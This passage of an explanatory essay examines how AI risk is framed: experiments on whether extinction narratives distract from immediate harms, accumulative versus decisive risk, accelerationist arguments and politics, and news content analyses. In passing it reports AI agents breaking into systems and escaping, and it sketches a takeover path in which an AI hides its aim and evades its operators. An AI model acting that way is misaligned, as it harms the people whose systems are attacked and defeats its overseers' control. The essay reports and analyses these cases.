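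He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, Brauner and Chan went further and argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An experiment can test whether ordinary readers are able to worry about both.

### What happened when people read about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before they had the results.

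The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group on the existential risks of AI, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

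Participants then rated possible outcomes on up to three measures: *capability* (how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it), *likelihood* (how likely the outcome was within ten years) and *impact* (how significant it would be if it happened). The first experiment measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

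The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk as a difference from the control group. *P* is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted *P* accounts for the number of hypotheses tested (69), because testing many hypotheses will produce some differences by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Difference | *P* | Adjusted *P* |
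|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
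| Immediate harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven rose. Only the rise of 0.18 in the first study is still clear after the adjustment, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis.

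The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second study. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter slightly less, as the contrast mechanism predicts. The adjusted *P* of 0.051 is too close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 to dismiss the result. But it did not replicate in the third study, which used the same question with a larger sample and found a rise of 0.11. Working back from its *P* value, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so there could still be a small distraction effect, but not one as large as in the second study. The third study included no Britons, so it would have missed an effect that exists only in Britain.

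Hoes and Gilardi also say that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks than with existential ones. Their third study supports a narrower claim. Participants thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms and thought those harms more likely, but rated the impact of both kinds about equally. It is odd to give human extinction about the same impact score as biased software. Participants may not have taken the extinction scenario literally, and a scale that stops at ten has little room to show that one disaster is thousands of times worse than another.

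### What five headlines cannot show

Participants read five headlines once and answered questions shortly afterwards. Someone who hears about extinction every week for a year might react differently, because their fear grows or because they get bored. Participants could also give every danger a ten, whereas a minister has to divide a limited budget. Asking people to divide a fixed sum between the dangers would have tested the distraction hypothesis more directly.

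A subtler problem is that the table compares people who read about extinction with a control group that read nothing, whereas critics such as Hanna and Bender fear that people read about extinction *instead of* discrimination or wage theft. Any alarming news about AI may make readers more suspicious of AI in general, which could hide some distraction. Comparing the extinction group directly with the group that read about immediate harms would better test what is lost when one story replaces the other.

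The experiments also took place two years before the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation. According to the data scientist David Shor, quoted in The Nation, 64 per cent of American voters now think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The figure doesn't measure whether they have become less worried about anything else.

### The attention of legislators and funders

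The experiments tested the contrast mechanism in ordinary readers. There is much less evidence about crowding out, which happens in newsrooms, parliaments and foundations. Arvind Narayanan, who used to accept the distraction argument, said when the study came out that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument is also wrong about public policy, because campaigners for AI ethics and AI safety have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

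His example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to prevent algorithms from worsening discrimination in housing and public benefits. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, which set back both causes. Hanna and Bender had cited the voluntary promises that AI companies made to Biden in the summer of 2023 as evidence that officials were being led towards theoretical threats. They were right that the promises were weak. But the companies also promised to develop watermarks and to study bias and privacy, so immediate harms were still on the agenda.

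Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the ethics-focused scholars with informing the EU's AI Act, which they describe as concentrating on present harms. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, after the pause letter and the statement on extinction had appeared earlier that year. This counts against a strong version of the distraction hypothesis, though nobody knows whether the Act would have been stricter without those warnings. Oldenburg and Papyshev think each frame narrows the choices that legislators consider, but they base this on one manifesto from each camp and did not measure what any legislature did.

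Gebru's recent criticism also fits badly with *Nature*'s. The editors feared that talk of all-powerful machines would weaken the case for regulation. According to MDZ, Gebru now complains that politicians base laws on press releases, that the time between a company's announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, and that the resulting laws are badly written. Too much hasty lawmaking is a different problem from too little regulation, and it looks more like the way politicians responded to Coxon's warning.

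It is harder to judge whether talk of extinction diverts money from work on immediate harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research suggesting that predictions of doom influence funding in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their donations. But a donor who pays for research on superintelligence might otherwise have given the money to malaria prevention, in which case research on bias lost nothing. To show that money was diverted, researchers would have to follow particular funders over time and check whether their grants for work on immediate harms shrank as their grants for work on extinction grew.

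### Two routes to catastrophe

Both sides of the dispute treat immediate harms and existential risks as separate things. Geoffrey Hinton made this assumption explicit in 2023, when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not as "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024) challenges the assumption in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A *decisive* risk is the familiar kind, a sudden large event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through many carbon dioxide emissions that each do little damage.

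A simple model with invented numbers shows how accumulative risk works. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 100 units. Each year, fraud, disinformation and job losses reduce that capacity by 8 units, and courts, schools and elections restore 5. The society could survive a shock of 60 at the start, but after 14 years its capacity is down to 58 and the same shock destroys it. If repairs kept up with the damage, it would still survive that shock. The important question about accumulative risk is therefore whether AI damages societies faster than they repair themselves, and a list of harms doesn't measure either rate.

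Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights have already worn down people's trust in institutions and in one another. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe any news source start rioting, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The story is coherent, but an attack on three continents at once is a large disruption, and a reader could reasonably conclude that it still causes much of the collapse.

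She answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that they were far less connected than the modern world, where a local failure can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting causes. She replies that regulators should try, by watching for early signs of instability. Her first reply explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, which her definition of an existential catastrophe requires.

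Kasirzadeh's argument refutes Hinton's distinction. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival still has reason to care about disinformation and failing institutions, because a divided society would cope badly with any emergency, including one involving a superintelligence. The argument also gives researchers in the two camps a reason to share methods. For example, Kasirzadeh mentions that tools for explaining a model's decisions began as a way to examine social harms, and safety researchers now use them to study more dangerous systems.

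It doesn't tell anyone how to divide a budget, though, and it may concede too much to the risk-focused side. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm has existential implications. A man wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error has suffered an injustice even if civilisation never comes close to collapse. On DAIR's view, he deserves attention for his own sake. If his case matters only because it could contribute to catastrophe, it will always rank below harms that seem likely to contribute more.

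The two kinds of risk also need different remedies. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For accumulative risks, she proposes many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. She thinks governments can combine the two. But central control could leave a few approved companies in charge of the most powerful systems, and concentrated power is one of the three harms on DAIR's list. Both camps could support independent audits and liability for damage. They would still argue about who may build the largest models, and it would be a mistake to call that argument a distraction.

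## The accelerationist frame

Accelerationists think companies should be free to build the largest models and should build them quickly. They present AI as a great benefit that caution and regulation would delay. The name comes from a small internet movement, but by 2026 the president of the United States and the heads of some of its richest companies were making much the same case.

### From an internet movement to government policy

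In 2022 a few writers on Twitter, mostly using pseudonyms, began calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, whose donors had funded much of the research on AI risk. The best known of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. He and his co-writers argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use up energy, that life, intelligence and markets keep getting better at this, and that people should therefore speed up the process. They didn't much mind whether the resulting intelligence was human. The argument is weakest where it moves from what the universe favours to what people should do, since a forest fire also uses up energy very fast and people still have good reason to put it out.

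Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more conventional moral case for the movement in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He named Beff Jezos among his "patron saints" but defended technology mainly for its effects on wealth and human lives.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical still. According to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*, it aims to win the "AI race" by speeding up innovation, building data centres and persuading allies to adopt American systems. It also calls for a "try-first" culture, even in regulated industries. By then, the argument for acceleration was based on competition with China instead of physics.

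### Whether delay costs lives

Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". 404 Media quoted the passage to object to it. Andreessen's argument holds only if AI will save many lives, slowing its development would postpone this, and the delay wouldn't prevent anything worse.

Many people who fear AI accept the first premise and dispute the third. Suppose powerful AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year pause would then lead to 10 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the threshold would be about one in 130. An accelerationist therefore has to believe either that extinction is extremely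 unlikely or that a pause would hardly reduce the risk. The second belief is easier to defend, because researchers might not learn much during a pause. These calculations use invented numbers, but Andreessen's argument also depends on counting deaths that nobody has observed.

The second premise, that slowing AI would delay cures, is weaker than it seems. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine. A pause in training larger general models would leave existing drug-discovery software in use, and where patient trials are the bottleneck, a model that arrives a year late may delay a cure by much less than a year. But general models now do some scientific work themselves, so a long pause would probably slow some research.

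The Pixel Envy blog post *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* points out that Andreessen doesn't use the word "murder" for deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If failing to prevent a death is murder, a company that skips a safety test and kills someone is at least as guilty as a regulator who delays a cure.

### Whether a rival will build it anyway

The race argument also has three premises: that a rival will build powerful AI whatever America does, that a slower America would fall behind, and that a world led by the rival would be worse than one in which America hurried. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, puts the second premise strongly. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him warning against "any policy that slows American model releases — even by a month".

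People who want AI to slow down often agree with part of this argument. Dario Amodei, for example, rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. The two sides disagree more deeply about whether the winner could control what it had built, as a simple game shows. In the game, two countries each choose to race or hold back, and the invented scores show how good each outcome is for the first country.

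| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| First country races, and the winner keeps control of its AI | 4 | 1 |
| First country races, and the winner probably loses control | 2 | 1 |

If the country that wins the AI race keeps control of its system, racing is the better choice whatever its rival does. If the winner will probably lose control, racing is better only when the rival races too, and both countries do best by holding back together. They would need a way to check that the other is holding back, which is hard but is a different problem from winning. The race argument is therefore much stronger for ordinary military or economic advantages than for a superintelligence that its builders might not control.

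The first premise also requires the rival's speed to be independent of America's, which is doubtful. Axios (2026) reported that in July the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's technology by distillation, probably with Nvidia chips. If he is right, slowing frontier development in America would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Zuckerberg's position is awkward because he fears losing even a month to foreign competitors but defends distillation on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe.

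### Whether engineers can fix the faults later

The third argument usually takes the form of Andrew Ng's comparison with aviation, where engineers made flying safe by finding and fixing faults. The comparison assumes that AI's faults will first cause failures people can survive, that engineers will hear about those failures, and that they can fix the faults faster than the systems become more dangerous.

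The strongest objection is to the first assumption. After an air crash, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can improve thousands of other aircraft, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone or put an AI permanently in charge. Accelerationists can answer that smaller failures will come first. The break-in at Hugging Face in July supports this answer, since it did limited damage and taught engineers a good deal. But small failures help only if the people who see them change what they do.

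Aviation is also a strange example for opponents of regulation, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, independent investigators publish what they find after a crash, and the authorities can ground a whole type of aircraft. They grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and American airlines couldn't fly it again for about 20 months. AI has no comparable system. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that AI companies often disclosed further escapes by their agents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. In November the government's AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks and energy companies to report attacks.

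### Jensen Huang

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is an energetic advocate of this frame. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says there's '0% chance' that world will end in 2030* reports that he told CBS News in September there was "a 0 per cent chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the industry should go "as fast as we can" but never ship unsafe products. He wants the government to rely on existing laws rather than write new rules for AI. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*, he meant product liability and cybersecurity laws.

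Neither Huang's zero nor Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a measurement. Huang was also talking about 2030 and Hubinger about the next ten years, so someone could think Huang almost right and still be very worried about 2035. Huang's point about liability is more useful, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But a court can't make a company pay more than it owns, so liability protects least against the largest disasters.

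Huang doesn't always sound so certain. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that weeks before the interview, he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026) that Huang was "talking his own book", or promoting what he sells, but seemed to be a genuine optimist.

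### Mark Zuckerberg

In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published on 10 August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says he expects superintelligence within a few years and argues that the main danger is a small group controlling it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He similarly argues that defenders with powerful AI could repair computer systems faster than criminals could attack them.

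The lawyer example works because a trial has two opposing sides and a judge to decide between them, which a biological attack does not. If a thousand people can design a dangerous virus, the 999 who don't want to release one can't protect others from the one who does, unless they also have vaccines and can distribute them in time. Zuckerberg admits that more humility is needed about biology, though he notes that attacks of this kind have been possible for decades and have rarely happened.

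Equal access wouldn't mean equal power either, because Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so rich customers could still buy far more intelligence than poor ones. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who supports open models but thinks only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's. DAIR's researchers, who also fear concentrated power, would count Meta among those who hold it.

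Zuckerberg also says little in his essay about AI that nobody controls, and spreading such an AI more widely doesn't make it obey its users. Platformer objects that he redefines safety as a question of who has power rather than whether people can control the systems. He published the essay days after Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Donald Trump

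On 14 September, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him as also calling AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil, gold or the internet. It notes that his financial disclosures show millions of dollars in technology share purchases. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump repeated the claim that day to an audience of technology executives when Huang put him on speakerphone mid-interview. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

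Accelerationists agree that the warnings about AI are wrong, but they agree less about why people give them. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Huang suspects some companies of wanting regulations "to their advantage". These accusations contradict each other, because the same rules can't both ruin the companies that ask for them and protect those companies from competition.

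Trump did tell the executives that "we have to be careful". He may also have been denying only that machines will take over the world, not that agents sometimes break into computers. That would explain how he could sign an agreement about such break-ins two weeks later.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Huang, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Elon Musk. Each company promised controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure problems get fixed.

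The accord's promises are sensible, but nobody can enforce them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its word. They did write that, later, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

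The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the White House wanted a name that captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Until then, most researchers had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. The order is a form of framing because it applies nearly the same word to software that government clerks already use.

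In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Some agencies have been tougher than the accord. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several of the leading companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the force, which is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met officials again on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that January date. The first real test will be whether the auditors publish findings that a company would rather hide.

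### AI money in the midterm elections

Two networks of political committees fought over AI in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants a single set of national rules to override state laws, and its main donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Anthropic gave half of the $80 million the group's political arm had raised. AI companies or their investors were therefore paying for much of both campaigns.

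NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the fullest count:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected by the time of the report | 41 | 10 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence. Several of the candidates it backed in riskier races lost. The best known was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party normally holds even though industry-linked committees had spent more than $4 million on her.

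Its most famous victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result is poor evidence that money decided the race.

Both networks spent mostly on primaries. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* cites an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Democrats won across the country in November, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* describes several who had campaigned against data centres. A voter who dislikes a data centre because of her electricity bill hasn't necessarily rejected the race argument or accepted that AI could kill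 her. The clearest conclusion is only that money couldn't protect candidates from a national swing or from the industry's unpopularity.

### When people can believe the benefits and doubt the dangers

Meredith Ringel Morris puts Andreessen's manifesto in her Hype category, which differs from her Doom category only on whether the result will be good. An accelerationist who expects AI to transform medicine but calls the danger science fiction therefore accepts one large claim and dismisses another that rests on much the same premise.

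Accelerationists can reasonably consider AI's benefits more likely than a takeover. Benefits can come from many ordinary uses, so if AI could help in a thousand separate ways and half of them come to nothing, people still get the other half. For a takeover, an AI must be capable enough, have an aim nobody intended, hide it, escape its operators and defeat everyone who tries to stop it. If each step has a 30 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 0.24 per cent.

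But the same calculation gives a higher risk when there are many attempts. If 40 separately built systems each carried that risk, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 9 per cent. Criminal misuse also takes fewer steps than a takeover.

The asymmetry is hardest to defend when the promised benefits are extreme. Zuckerberg thinks AI will help scientists cure or prevent all diseases much sooner than the end of the century. A system that could do this would know enough biology to help somebody make a new disease. He more or less concedes this when he writes that the skills for designing drugs can also be used to design harmful compounds. He therefore can't argue that AI is too weak to be dangerous, and has to show instead that defenders would win.

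Extreme benefits also depend on many things going right. Morris gives the example of the Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed quickly but many people couldn't get and others refused. Curing every disease would require trials, factories, hospitals and willing patients as well as capable AI.

Huang is more consistent than Zuckerberg on this point. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* reports that he doesn't expect an all-powerful AI any time soon and doesn't want one. Someone who expects very useful tools but no superintelligence can sensibly expect large benefits and no apocalypse. But he also has less reason to hurry, because the benefits he would delay are smaller than those of superintelligence.

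### Regulation, pauses and open models

People who accept the frame usually want the government to apply existing law before writing new law, and prefer a single national standard to fifty state ones. They oppose a pause because they think it would lead to more deaths, help China and stop engineers from learning.

Accelerationists can support some safety rules. Leading the Future says it supports "a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Fox News, though a weak national law that cancelled strong state laws would also fit that description. Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government access to new models during training, so that officials can find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before the model's public release. He told Axios that Meta's independent directors would have the power to approve the safety criteria for its releases. Huang said he wanted to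 discuss global standards with Xi Jinping, China's president. These measures don't limit the pace of development, which is why accelerationists can support them and why Amodei thinks companies need to do more.

Open models, which anyone can download and modify, divide accelerationists. The argument against delay supports them, because more people can use a free model sooner, and so does Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power. The race argument counts against them, because a Chinese laboratory can download an American model on the day of its release. A developer also can't recall a downloaded model after someone finds a dangerous fault in it, so anyone who plans to fix problems after release has a reason to keep the most powerful models closed.

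## How news coverage presents AI

Most people learn what Jensen Huang or Evan Hubinger said about AI from a journalist, who chose which words to quote and whom to ask for a reply. Some critics say reporters simply repeat companies' promises, while others say they are obsessed with killer robots. Researchers can test both complaints by counting how often each subject appears in a large sample of articles.

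### How researchers analyse coverage

To study news coverage through *content analysis*, researchers choose outlets and a period, search a database for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and discard articles that only mention AI in passing. This last step can remove most of them. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, started with 48,201 articles, including false matches such as stories about Air India, and kept 8,924.

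Coders then answer the same questions about every article, for example whether it mostly describes benefits or costs. Several people usually code some of the same articles, so that the researchers can check whether the answers depend on who is reading. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If coders answering at random would disagree about half the articles, and the real coders disagree about a tenth, alpha is 0.8. A high alpha shows that the coders applied the instructions consistently, but the instructions may still be poor.

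Findings about how news presents AI also depend on which outlets, months and pieces of text researchers choose. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, collected a headline from the Independent announcing that Elon Musk would launch a chatbot called TruthGPT after warning of "annihilation". The headline could be counted both as a story about a company's product and as a warning of danger. The article itself may have been calmer. Studying pictures can give a different result. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, examined 818 images from six German print outlets and found more people than robots.

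### Three American newspapers in the year before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022. It included an article only if the database listed AI as a main subject and the title or first paragraph discussed AI. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables, with an alpha generally above 0.8.

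The coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its drawbacks, which benefits and drawbacks it mentioned, and whom it quoted. They separately marked *hype rhetoric*, such as comparisons with the mastery of fire, and *disappointment rhetoric*, which describes AI as falling short of earlier promises.

Most of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied contained neither hype nor disappointment about AI. Disappointment was more common than hype, and some articles, such as a New York Times piece on the failed ambitions for IBM's Watson, were about little else. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from someone in the industry. Ninety per cent of the articles focused on the present. Only five mentioned a fear of mass job losses, few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Vicsek and colleagues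 conclude that the coverage was cautious and describe the period as one of disillusionment.

Cautious coverage isn't necessarily negative. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. The most common complaint, in 53 per cent, was that AI had technical shortcomings, while 57 per cent described AI that worked well. About four in ten compared the present with the future, and most of those forecast improvement.

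The Journal also had a large effect on the overall balance because it supplied nearly half the articles and was much more positive than the other two papers.

| Articles | Number | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| New York Times | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people invested in the AI product discussed | 52 | 21% | 71% |
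| Quoting those people and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Quoting only others, or nobody | 41 | 71% | 12% |

If each newspaper counted equally, the result would be almost a tie, with 42 per cent mostly positive and 40 per cent mostly negative.

The study's most useful result concerns "invested" sources, the people who develop or sell the product in an article. They include university researchers, who may need funding or simply believe in their own work. When only invested people spoke, 71 per cent of articles were mostly positive, compared with 12 per cent when none did. The newspapers' different attitudes can't account for this gap, because the share of mostly positive articles ranged only from 29 per cent in the Post to 58 per cent in the Journal.

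But the subject of a story may determine both its sources and its tone, so the quotations may not have caused the difference. A reporter covering a product launch tends to call the company, while one investigating a wrongful arrest tends to call a lawyer. Reporters can also disagree with their only source. In the New York Times, journalists added criticism of their own, so 38 per cent of the articles that quoted only invested people still stressed costs, compared with 7 per cent in the Journal.

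Vicsek and colleagues measured excited language and the volume of coverage. These measures don't show whether claims went beyond the evidence, since a restrained article can still mislead. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that readers who see mostly AI's present problems may assume that the future will be much the same. Readers who assumed this in June 2022 would have been poorly prepared for the release of ChatGPT five months later.

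### Whether the studies contradict one another

Earlier researchers found coverage friendlier to the industry. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of British reporting. The outlets were the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and its website, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, according to a University of Cambridge talk announcement. Nearly 60 per cent of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

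Nielsen also summarises a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who examined 30 published studies. They found a strong increase in coverage, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". A factsheet from CAIS, a German internet research centre, likewise describes the coverage of those years as mostly optimistic and focused on benefits.

Roe and Perkins found much more alarm in 2023. They sorted 671 British headlines from January to May into themes, and the largest, "impending danger", accounted for 37 per cent. Another 26 per cent explained AI or announced a new feature, 13 per cent described something useful it could do, and 11 per cent described errors or misuse.

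Coverage can be positive without being hype, as when a reporter describes hospital software that reads scans faster. The Brause review's finding that coverage is mostly positive is therefore compatible with the lack of hype in the American newspapers, where benefits also outweighed costs overall. Companies were prominent in the American coverage too, with three-quarters of the articles quoting someone from a company and only eight articles quoting an activist.

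Coverage can also be both alarming and led by industry. One of the danger headlines, from the Telegraph, reported that the head of OpenAI had told American senators AI could do "significant harm". The danger theme also included a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk, so the 37 per cent isn't the share that predicted extinction. Editors write headlines to attract readers, so a sample of headlines will probably look more dramatic than a sample of whole articles.

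Part of the difference is a real change over time. In *A Semi-Automated Narrative Analysis Through Frame Semantics*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) applied the same method to 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Media attention rose tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with dangers and risks. A change of method can't explain that shift. But Vicsek and colleagues also cite a preprint that found that positive coverage still dominated after the release, so the size of the change is uncertain.

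Some coverage doesn't fit a scale from positive to negative. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. It reports a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI's impact is certain but its direction isn't. A coder who recorded only praise and blame would miss this assumption of inevitability, which Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rejects.

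The two British studies disagree about whether coverage varies with an outlet's politics. The 2018 study found that right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. Roe and Perkins found few such differences, perhaps because headlines are too short to show them. They also say the 2018 researchers found a sensationalist focus on existential threats, which is hard to reconcile with the Reuters Institute's own summary of that study.

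### How much of the caution is about AI

North American journalists may sound gloomy about AI partly because they take that tone on most topics. Piper and Pearman studied coverage from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate each article's tone and state the lesson a reader might take from it. They did the same for 4,000 articles that their search had picked up but that weren't mainly about AI.

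In North America, 33.1 per cent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of the articles on other subjects. In the other three regions, between 12.8 and 14.7 per cent of the AI articles were negative. North American readers therefore see much more negative coverage of AI than Indian readers do, but not because North American journalists single AI out for criticism. Their coverage of AI was most negative in stories about politics and more positive in stories about its use in health care and finance.

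Piper and Pearman also found that cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American articles about AI, and that the gap shrank to 5.0 points after they adjusted for tone. This adjustment probably removes too much, because warnings are usually negative and tone is therefore partly what they were trying to explain. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence, although those articles all matched a search for AI and may not represent the news as a whole. Also, few people in China or the Middle East get their news from English-language outlets.

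Language models make it practical to code samples of this size, but they can be wrong. Human judges rated 96 per cent of the moral keywords from GPT-4o and 82 per cent of those from Gemini as at least moderately relevant. The two models' rankings of the most frequent keywords agreed only weakly to moderately, so the broad contrast between regions is more reliable than the result for any single keyword.

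### The disputes beneath the camps

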